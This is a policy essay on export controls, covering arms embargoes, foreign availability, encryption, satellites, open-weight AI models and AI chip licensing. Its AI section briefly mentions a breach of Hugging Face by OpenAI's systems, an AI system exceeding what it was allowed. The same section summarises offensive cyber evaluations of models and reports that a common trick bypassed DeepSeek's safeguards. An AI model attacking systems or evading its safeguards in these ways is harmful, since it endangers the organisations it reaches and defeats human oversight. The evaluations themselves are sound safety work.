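Germany began to give way within months. In March 2019 it extended the halt but let companies continue some joint projects with European partners, provided they tried to keep the finished weapons out of the Yemen war. In September 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz's government approved ammunition and equipment for Saudi Typhoons and Tornados under a joint program with Britain, Italy and Spain. In January 2024 it dropped its opposition to the new Typhoon sale. Foreign minister Annalena Baerbock pointed out that Saudi Arabia was by then shooting down missiles that Yemen's Houthi forces had fired at Israel.

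The halt held up an important sale for more than five years. But it followed a murder that caused international outrage, and it ended when Germany changed its view of Saudi Arabia's strategic value.

### Which criteria have held

Governments have kept general commitments to restraint least well. The German coalition's promise left the government to decide which exports counted as exceptions, and the EU governments that armed Libya had all signed up to the European criteria. Schulze, Pamp and Thurner studied German deliveries of major weapons from 1953 to 2013 in *Economic Incentives and the Effectiveness of Nonproliferation Norms* (2017). They found that Germany often broke standards against supplying countries at war or with severe human rights violations, and blamed vague rules and secretive decisions. According to the Centre for European Reform, the EU would also have to change its treaties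 before it could punish members that break the arms export rules.

Governments are more likely to comply with a duty to assess risk if someone can take them to court over it. Judges can make officials examine evidence they would rather avoid, and a case can delay sales while ministers reconsider. But British judges have left the final decision to ministers, so the duty mainly affects how carefully a government decides. It is most effective when the government has overlooked something and least effective when ministers have considered the danger and still want the sale.

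Bans on a named type of transfer or a named buyer have the best compliance record. Schulze and colleagues found that Germany complied fully with multilateral arms embargoes after 1990, while often disregarding the vaguer standards. An embargo leaves officials less room to redescribe the facts, and outsiders can more easily spot a breach. Germany has since adopted a narrow rule of its own. In July 2019 the government decided in principle to stop licensing small arms for countries outside the EU, NATO and a few close partners, according to a report from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF 2020).

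The record may make embargoes look more effective than they are, because governments agree to them most readily when they have little to lose. The EU's arms embargo on China is a harder test, since China is a valuable customer. It dates from the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and between 2003 and 2005 several governments wanted to lift it, partly to improve trade. Erickson reports that France, Italy and Germany had already interpreted it loosely enough to allow some transfers. It survived because lifting it required every member state to agree. Renewing the EU's arms embargo on Syria in 2013 also required unanimity. That embargo ended because Britain and France, which wanted the option of arming the rebels, objected to renewing it, although the other 25 governments wanted to keep it.

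## Whether refusing a license matters when others sell the same thing

An embargo can keep a weapon from a government if every supplier joins it. A country that acts alone in refusing a license may achieve much less, because the buyer can go to another supplier. Exporters often oppose controls by pointing to foreign availability, which means that a supplier outside the control offers a comparable item.

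Suppose BIS refuses to license the gravity meter, and the survey company buys a similar one from a manufacturer in another country. The navy that BIS was worried about gets its measurements anyway. The American manufacturer loses the sale and perhaps the customer, while its competitor has more money to spend on the next model. BIS also can't attach conditions to the foreign instrument, as it could have with a license. The refusal might leave the United States slightly less safe than the sale would have.

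### Foreign availability in American law

Congress gave this argument legal force in the Export Administration Act of 1979, and the regulations written under that act have not been repealed. Under BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the bureau gathers evidence and the commerce secretary decides whether foreign availability exists. Exporters and the technical committees that advise BIS can submit evidence.

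The Code of Federal Regulations (*§ 768.6*) lists four criteria that the foreign item has to meet: available-in-fact, non-US source, sufficient quantity and comparable quality. BIS can't recommend a positive finding unless the item meets all four. A quantity is sufficient if it would defeat the purpose of the control, so a workshop that builds three gravity meters a year probably wouldn't make enough.

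After a positive finding, the government normally has to lift the control, but the President can keep it on national security grounds. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) then requires the government to negotiate with the other country to stop the sales, explain to two congressional committees the security interest at stake, and publish a notice of the decision. The 1979 act allowed at most 18 months for negotiations, after which the control was supposed to end.

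This procedure covers only national security controls, so an exporter can't use it against a control imposed for other reasons, such as human rights. It also rests on an act that Congress mostly repealed in 2018. The replacement act's policy statement describes controls by one country on widely available items as generally less effective, but neither that statement nor the act's test for emerging technologies requires BIS to lift a control.

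### Replies to the argument

A substitute is rarely identical. The foreign gravity meter might be good enough to find ore but too imprecise to guide a submarine, in which case refusing the license still denies the buyer that military use. It might arrive a year later, which matters a great deal to a navy at war. Or it might be easier to trace, because a buyer who has to go through a middleman leaves invoices and bank transfers that an intelligence agency can follow.

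Every supplier can also make the same argument. If three countries make good gravity meters, officials in each can point to the other two, and the navy can choose among three sellers whose governments all think refusal is useless. Each government is right that it could not stop the sale alone, but the three could stop it together. A government that has already refused is better placed to propose a joint refusal, because it is hard to ask others to give up sales that one is still making.

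A supplier may also refuse to take part in a wrong regardless of what others do. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in a laboratory working on chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but if he turns the job down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and push the research further. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be doing the work.

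A government could argue that refusing to sell electric-shock devices to a police force that tortures prisoners does nothing for the prisoners if the police buy the devices elsewhere, while workers in the exporting country lose their jobs. The case for refusing anyway seems strong when the seller knows the item will probably be used for torture, and weak when nearly all the buyers are harmless, as with gravity meters. European law leans towards refusal for weapons, since none of the EU's eight criteria makes an exception for arms that the buyer could get elsewhere.

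### How encryption stopped being a munition

American encryption policy in the 1990s was a long test of these arguments. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper can try every key, but each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

Until late 1996, the US Munitions List included encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, so the State Department licensed their export alongside that of missiles and tanks. Companies such as Netscape made a strong version of their software for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government said it needed the controls for national security,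 foreign policy and law enforcement, while the industry complained that it could not sell what foreigners could already buy from others, and that legitimate users abroad had to do without strong American products.

Encryption software was already getting past the controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. His company later published PGP's source code as a printed book, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Encryption limited to 40 bits was also becoming poor protection for anyone. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used idle computers at his institute to break a message protected by Netscape's export version in eight days.

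In May 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* at Congress's request. Its committee concluded that wider use of encryption would on balance do more good than harm, and recommended relaxing export controls in stages without abolishing them. Under its proposal, companies could easily export 56-bit products, and could sell stronger ones to approved foreign companies that agreed to provide decrypted data when lawfully asked. Thirteen of the sixteen members had security clearances, but the committee found that the country could debate the policy reasonably without classified information.

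President Clinton disagreed about the secrecy. In Executive Order 13026, issued that November, he moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and declared that the 1979 act's foreign-availability provisions did not apply to it. His reason, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 13026* (1997), was that the public and the courts could not examine the facts about foreign products without risking the release of classified information. He told Congress that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available from foreign sources." The order let the commerce secretary consider foreign products but never required the secretary to grant a license because of them.

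There was a reasonable case for this position. PGP was free, but most people never installed it, so it could be available to everyone and still protect very few of the people an intelligence agency wanted to listen to. If Netscape and Microsoft had shipped strong encryption worldwide by default, criminals and foreign officials who had never thought about encryption would have had it too.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the Commerce Department's new regulations into effect at the end of that year. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted plans for adding key recovery, which would let police obtain a user's key with legal authority. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length after a one-time review. Foreign customers had a reason to avoid such products, since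 the American government might be able to get the key. In 1998 the administration relaxed the rules for banks, and at the end of that year it stopped requiring recovery plans for 56-bit products. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that could find a 56-bit key in under three days.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States as of June 1999. It reported especially rapid growth in products for email and private networks. At least 167 of the 805, about a fifth, used algorithms then considered strong. The count clearly shows that foreign suppliers existed, but it is weaker evidence of quality and does not show how many people used the products. The industry sponsored the survey. CSPRI, the university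 institute behind the project, says on its page *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* that the survey arguably led to changes in the export rules.

As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms export license. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge in California held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on publication. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate review by a court.

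That ruling never became a settled precedent, because the appeals court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge dismissed the remaining claims after the government said it would not enforce the new rules against Bernstein's work. In a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor, another appeals court held in 2000 that encryption source code is protected speech.

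The administration announced its change of policy on September 16, 1999, and published the new regulations on January 14, 2000. Companies could now export encryption with keys of any length to private customers in most countries. The government kept a technical review before sale, reports after export, and a license process for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, militaries and "nations of concern," according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Anyone could publish source code online without a review if they told the government where it was posted.

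### What changed the encryption rules

Commercial interests probably explain most of the timing and breadth of this change. Online shopping and banking had created a large market for strong encryption, and software companies had support in Congress. The Congressional Research Service records several bills on encryption exports in 1999, including one that the Senate Commerce Committee approved without amendment. By acting before Congress did, the administration could keep product reviews and controls on exports to foreign governments, which Congress might have removed.

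The courts had a narrower influence. The May 1999 ruling came four months before the announcement, but it protected people who published source code and gave Microsoft no right to sell a finished program. The exemption for public source code in the 2000 regulations looks most like a response to Bernstein, while the relaxation for commercial products went far beyond anything he had won.

Technical change had weakened the old policy from the start. The internet made it hard to stop copies from spreading, and faster computers made the permitted 40-bit and 56-bit keys weak enough for thieves to break, so the government could no longer offer them as a reasonable compromise. But faster computers don't explain why the government let companies export 128-bit encryption, which was still unbreakable in practice in 2000.

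Foreign availability had mattered politically even though Clinton had removed it from the legal test. The foreign-availability procedure still excludes encryption items that were once on the Munitions List (eCFR, *§ 768.1 Introduction*). The weakened products also outlasted the policy, creating a security risk that neither side had taken into account. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force some modern browsers and websites to use export-grade encryption left over from the 1990s and then break it.

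### Satellites after 1999

Commercial communications satellites moved in the opposite direction, from Commerce's control list to the Munitions List. Congress ordered the change in 1998, after American manufacturers had helped China investigate rocket failures in ways that might also have improved its missiles. From March 1999, exporters needed State Department licenses even to discuss many technical details with companies in allied countries. These controls encouraged a French-led competitor to develop and sell satellites without controlled American parts, which China could launch on its own rockets.

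The cost of the controls to American manufacturers is disputed. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated that manufacturers lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. A survey by the Air force and the Commerce Department put lost foreign sales at about $2.35 billion from 2003 to 2006, or less than $600 million a year. Both estimates relied on information from the industry, and neither could fully separate the effect of the controls from the effects of the telecommunications slump after 2000 or of better European products. A law signed in January 2013 allowed the President to loosen the controls, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, but the ban on sending them to China remained.

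### How far behind the substitutes for American models are

An open-weight Chinese model easily meets three of the four criteria in the foreign-availability rules. Anyone can download it, the developer is outside the United States, and the number of copies is unlimited. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have passed a billion downloads, according to the National Law Review. The fourth criterion is comparable quality, which was also in dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic claimed that other models could already match the behavior reported to the government.

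Testers usually express quality as a lag, the number of months between the release of the best open-weight model and that of the closed model whose scores it has just matched. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, collects several such estimates in *Open-weight models*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that CAISI judged was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry measured its successor for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

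| Published | Tester | Skill | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall | Leading models | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall | Leading models since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
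| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | Leading models | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The estimates range from three to eight months, partly because the testers used different tests. CAISI found no real gap on competition mathematics. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one test, between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 97.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100%, but the test was too easy to distinguish the three models. GLM-5.2 did much worse on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, scoring 42% compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

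Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private tests often show a wider gap. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The gap also tends to grow with the length and difficulty of the task. AISI tested models on "The Last Ones," a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched the most capable closed models from four months earlier on short exercises, but in the long attack it kept up with Opus 4.6 only until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. It also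 considers the results from the long attack weaker evidence, because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

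Distillation may be one reason for that difference, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A closed model that usually refuses to write a complete attack produces few examples for another model to copy. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much distillation went into Kimi K3.

Open-weight models soon improved at attacks on browsers. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai claimed in August that GLM-5.3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, and at first limited access to selected security partners. Researchers at Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

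A November test by the Israeli security company A Security was even more favorable to the open models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, ahead of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 for the cheapest closed model. The test didn't include Anthropic's models, and finding flaws in web applications is a different task from taking over a browser.

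A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 had already reached 60. Nobody knew in June how long an open model would need to get from 51 to 60. AISI likewise warns that its four-month figure doesn't predict how quickly open models will match the large jumps in cyber capability it saw in closed models in April 2026.

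There is no agreed limit on how far a substitute can lag and still count as comparable. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large an American lead over China would be enough and hearing no clear answer. A sensible threshold would depend on what defenders can do with the time. A six-month lag helps a great deal if they can fix most of the flaws a new model finds within six months, but it only postpones much of the damage if hospitals and utilities take years to update their systems.

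### What a refused misuser loses

Most of the American scores above overstate what an ordinary customer can do with the models. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards when it tested them, but the public versions block many dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. A criminal who can't get past Anthropic's filters may therefore lose very little by switching to an open-weight model. A foreign army that wanted an American model's weights would lose more if the license were refused, because it could strip the safeguards from those weights.

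Refusal may also send users to a less safe product. In 2025 NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The American provider also can no longer monitor those users. But a refusal does less harm to most customers, who are honest, if they have a good substitute. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems.

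The supply of substitutes depends partly on other American licensing decisions. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. It argues that China could not keep up without American help, especially chips. If that is right, a government that approves chip sales to China weakens its case for refusing to export models later.

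### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer applies for a license to supply a powerful model to a group of foreign companies, and the sale is worth $60 million. Officials estimate a 0.2% chance that someone among the customers will use the model to cause a disaster costing $50 billion. The expected harm is therefore $100 million. If no one else sold a comparable model, officials weighing harm against value would refuse.

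Suppose the misusers could turn to an open-weight model and cause 81% of the expected harm anyway. Refusing the license would still leave $81 million of harm, so granting it would add only $19 million, and officials would approve it. If the misusers could cause only 20% of the harm with the open-weight model, granting the license would add $80 million, and officials would refuse.

If *H* is the expected harm without substitutes and *s* is the share of that harm that substitutes would make possible anyway, the license adds *H* × (1 − *s*) in harm. For a sale worth $60 million and an *H* of $100 million, the decision changes when *s* is 40%, because below that the license adds more harm than the sale is worth.

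Suppose the customers raise their offer to $100 million. The sale is now worth more than the $80 million of added harm, so a regulator using a weighing rule would approve the license even with the poor substitute. A regulator using a fixed limit of 0.1% on the chance of such a disaster would still refuse it, because the higher offer does not change the 0.2% risk.

| Harm possible with substitutes | Harm added by the license | Weighing, $60 million sale | Weighing, $100 million sale | Risk limit of 0.1% |
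|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $80 million | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| 81% | $19 million | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

The fixed limit has a drawback too, because with the good substitute it blocks a $60 million sale to prevent $19 million of expected harm. A government could avoid this by applying the limit only to the risk that the license adds. The added chance of disaster would be about 0.04% with the good substitute and 0.16% with the poor one, so officials would approve the first license and refuse the second, whatever the customers offered to pay.

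Such a rule depends heavily on the estimate of *s*, and the developer has an incentive to say it is high. Officials can roughly check the estimate using the number of months before an equally good open model would arrive. If misusers would cause harm evenly over two years and the open model would arrive after four and a half months, they could still cause about 81% of the harm with substitutes. But this assumes that defenders do nothing in the meantime. If they fix the most dangerous flaws first, *s* falls and refusing the license prevents more harm.

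## Payments, investment terms and limits in AI chip licenses

In the worked example, the developer kept everything its customers paid. Since 2025, the US government has sought a share of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China, and it has asked buyers in the Persian Gulf to invest in American data centers.

Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the chips that train and run frontier models. BIS has restricted sales of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China since October 2022. It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

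### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within the limits BIS set in 2023. Its TPP is about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter when the April 2025 letter imposed a license requirement, which stopped another $2.5 billion of shipments. Nvidia's final charge for unsold chips and supply contracts was $4.5 billion, somewhat less than it first announced.

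In July 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would grant licenses to sell the H20 chip to China after all. The next month President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales, and its competitor AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Trump, who called the H20 obsolete, said he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down.

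If the chip was obsolete, the government could have approved the sales without a payment. A revenue share moves part of the sale's value from the company to the Treasury without reducing any danger the chip poses. It may reduce sales a little if Nvidia raises its prices, but a flat rate applies equally to hospitals and weapons laboratories. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales whose risks it is supposed to judge. Supporters can reply that the public should share the profit because it bears the risk, but this only justifies taxing sales that have been approved on other grounds.

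The arrangement raised little money. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that U.S. officials expected at least 15% of revenue from H20 sales but had not published a regulation requiring it. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20, and sales came to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. A 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

### The H200 and its conditions

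On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a 25% cut of the sales, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same total processing performance (TPP), which is nearly seven times the H20's.

The January 2026 rule that introduced case-by-case review covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which Trump had also approved, has a TPP of about 20,900. BIS seems to have set these limits to include products that the President had already decided to allow.

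Several of the rule's conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States. The cap also has a security purpose, because BIS wanted these conditions to keep China's computing capacity from exceeding America's. But the cap rises with shipments to American users, regardless of what Chinese laboratories could do with the extra chips.

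Other conditions cover the buyer and the chip. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter must list remote users connected to China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must run tests in the United States on samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims. These tests can catch mislabeled chips but can't show how the buyer will use the chips. If an exporter neither supplies the certification nor commits to doing so before shipping, officials start from a presumption of denial.

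Few H200s reached China in the first six months. Under Secretary Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) makes clear that American refusals were only part of the explanation. China's government also has a say, and Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials were telling agents not to bring H200s into the country.

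Members of Congress still worried about the approvals. In November 2026, after Congress released information about the Nvidia and AMD sales Commerce had approved, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions were necessary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

### Whether the government may charge for a license

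The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application" for a license. On a plain reading, this rules out granting H20 licenses in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The government might answer that the ban covers only administrative charges, and that the act lets BIS attach conditions to an approval. But the ban would have little effect if officials could make a payment lawful by calling it a condition.

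A separate objection is that Article I of the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, a ban the Supreme Court has enforced strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court unanimously held that a harbor charge of 0.125% of a cargo's value was a tax when applied to exports. The government had called the charge a user fee, but the Court reasoned that a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much its owner uses a harbor. A charge of 15% of revenue has the same defect, since reviewing an application for a billion dollars of chips does not cost a thousand times as much as reviewing one for a million.

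The government's best defense of the payment is that Nvidia agreed to it. A tax is compulsory, whereas Nvidia could have avoided the payment by giving up the Chinese market. However, courts don't always let the government bargain for what the Constitution forbids it to take, and Nvidia needed the government's permission to sell. The company had little reason to sue, because 85% of the revenue was better than none. Its competitors and ordinary taxpayers would struggle to show a court that the payment injured them.

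The government used a different mechanism, a tariff, for the H200. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the new review policy came in parallel with a higher tariff on chips at the same performance thresholds. The tariff was 25% and exempted chips for American data centers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* points out that the softer policy covers only exports from the United States, and the chips have to pass their tests there. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. An H200 made there and bound for Shanghai therefore has to enter the United States first, and the importer owes the tariff on arrival.

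The import charge is easier to defend legally, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports and the importer pays whether or not BIS later grants a license. A challenger could still argue that the charge is in effect an export tax, since its exemptions mean it falls largely on chips that will soon be re-exported. The President also imposed it under a law meant for imports that threaten national security, which does not easily describe chips that stop in the United States for testing.

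### Investment in place of a fee

In May 2025 the United States agreed with the United Arab Emirates to support a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. American officials had worried for years that chips sent to the Gulf might end up helping China, partly because G42, the leading Emirati AI company, had used equipment from Huawei. The UAE promised to align its security rules with America's and to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own.

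The licenses required the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on AI infrastructure at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

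Tom's Hardware overstates the cost of a dollar-for-dollar investment rule when it calculates that the rule would double the price of chips for foreign buyers. Unlike a 25% fee, which a buyer never gets back, an investment in a Texas data center gives the buyer part ownership and may earn a return. The rule's cost to the buyer is any extra return it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

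There is also a better security argument for matched investment than for a fee. If each new data center in Abu Dhabi brings a similar one in the United States, the UAE's share of the two countries' combined capacity grows more slowly than it otherwise would. But preventing misuse of the Abu Dhabi data center still depends on the inspections and customer checks in the license.

In March 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that officials were discussing how to formalize the Middle East approach. The reported plan set terms according to the size of the purchase:

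| Size of purchase | Reported terms |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300 chips | Faster approval |
| Medium-sized deployments | Permission before applying for a license, disclosure of business activities, possible on-site inspections |
| 200,000 chips or more for one entity in one country | Investment in American AI infrastructure and security assurances between governments |

Commerce denied that the plan was a return to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." But the plan would have been stricter in some ways. Tom's Hardware points out that companies in closely allied countries would have needed prior permission for more than 1,000 chips, and that the Diffusion Rule never required buyers to invest in the United States. The plan reserved government-to-government assurances for the largest clusters, where misuse could do the most damage. The buyers of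 these clusters also have the most money to invest, so the officials reviewing the riskiest applications would have had the strongest commercial reason to approve them. The rule BIS published in November 2026 did not adopt these tiers.

The Gulf approach continues in the rules for the UAE. According to The Legal 500, officials have reviewed most applications to send advanced chips there under a presumption of approval since July 2026, and certain listed companies need no license. These companies must still obey the controls on particular uses and users.

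The administration has also tried to sell American AI in complete packages. In July 2025 Trump ordered Commerce to create the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Selected packages can receive federal loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help. The order requires every package to comply with export controls, so Commerce could select a package and still have to refuse it a license.

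### The November 2026 limit on rented computing power

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one. Selling the chip to its foreign subsidiary also required a license, because the requirement had applied since November 2023 to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this on May 31, 2026, to clear up doubts left by the collapse of the Diffusion Rule. The law was less clear if a Malaysian company owned the chips and a Chinese developer used them over the internet.

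The interim final rule of November 19 covers such arrangements by controlling the supply of chips. A supplier needs a license if it knows that covered chips will go to a data center outside the United States that supplies more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

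Aggregate TPP is the number of chips multiplied by the TPP of each. Suppose a data center operator in Japan owns 5,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese company. The rented chips have an aggregate TPP of about 9.5 million, so the operator doesn't need a license under this provision. If the customer rents another 200, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the operator needs a license from BIS, even though the chips have not moved. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. For Nvidia's newer B200, the limit is about 330 chips.

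The limit is low for a company that wants to train a frontier model. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the Diffusion Rule used as its threshold. But they could repeat the final training of V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that this training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips about as fast as the H100.

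A company can't avoid the limit by spreading one training run over several sites, because data centers networked to share work count together. It could, however, rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centers to answer customers' questions, since that work doesn't require the sites to work together.

The limit also applies if a customer outside the restricted countries trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). For example, a developer in Singapore can't rent the chips to train a model for a Chinese client.

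Under this rule, "knowledge" of a prohibited use includes awareness that one is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers are expected to ask who owns and controls a data center's customers. If the data center won't answer, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping, or BIS will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The supplier must also warn the buyer in writing that a later change in customers may require a license.

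The rest of the rule combines new restrictions with exemptions for particular businesses:

| Provision | What it does | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Five added destinations | Requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Security |
| American-owned buyers | Waives that license if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports monthly | Commerce |
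| Recommender systems | Excludes computing power used only to recommend products or content, if the supplier files details with BIS | Commerce |
| Existing services | Gives data centers 90 days to obtain a license for Chinese customers they already serve | Commerce |
| Chip factories and packagers | Narrows the ways they can show that a foreign designer's chip is not a restricted one | Security |

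BIS chose the five countries because it believes they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Officials review license applications for these countries case by case. They consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and how much it cooperates with BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government can also impose import restrictions or new license rules on a country that tolerates evasion. This gives the five governments a reason to police their own data centers.

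The waiver for American-owned buyers makes some sense for security, because US authorities can more easily investigate an American parent company. It also gives those buyers a commercial advantage, since an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without waiting for a license, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply. Both companies are still subject to the limit on serving Chinese companies.

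The exclusion for recommender systems helps online shops and social media platforms, whose software chooses what to show each user. A system that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. The same chips can do either job, so BIS has to rely on the supplier's information about how the customer uses them. The rule is also unclear about how long the exclusion lasts. Katten notes that the regulation contains no time limit, but its introduction says that such operators may continue for 90 days and then need a license.

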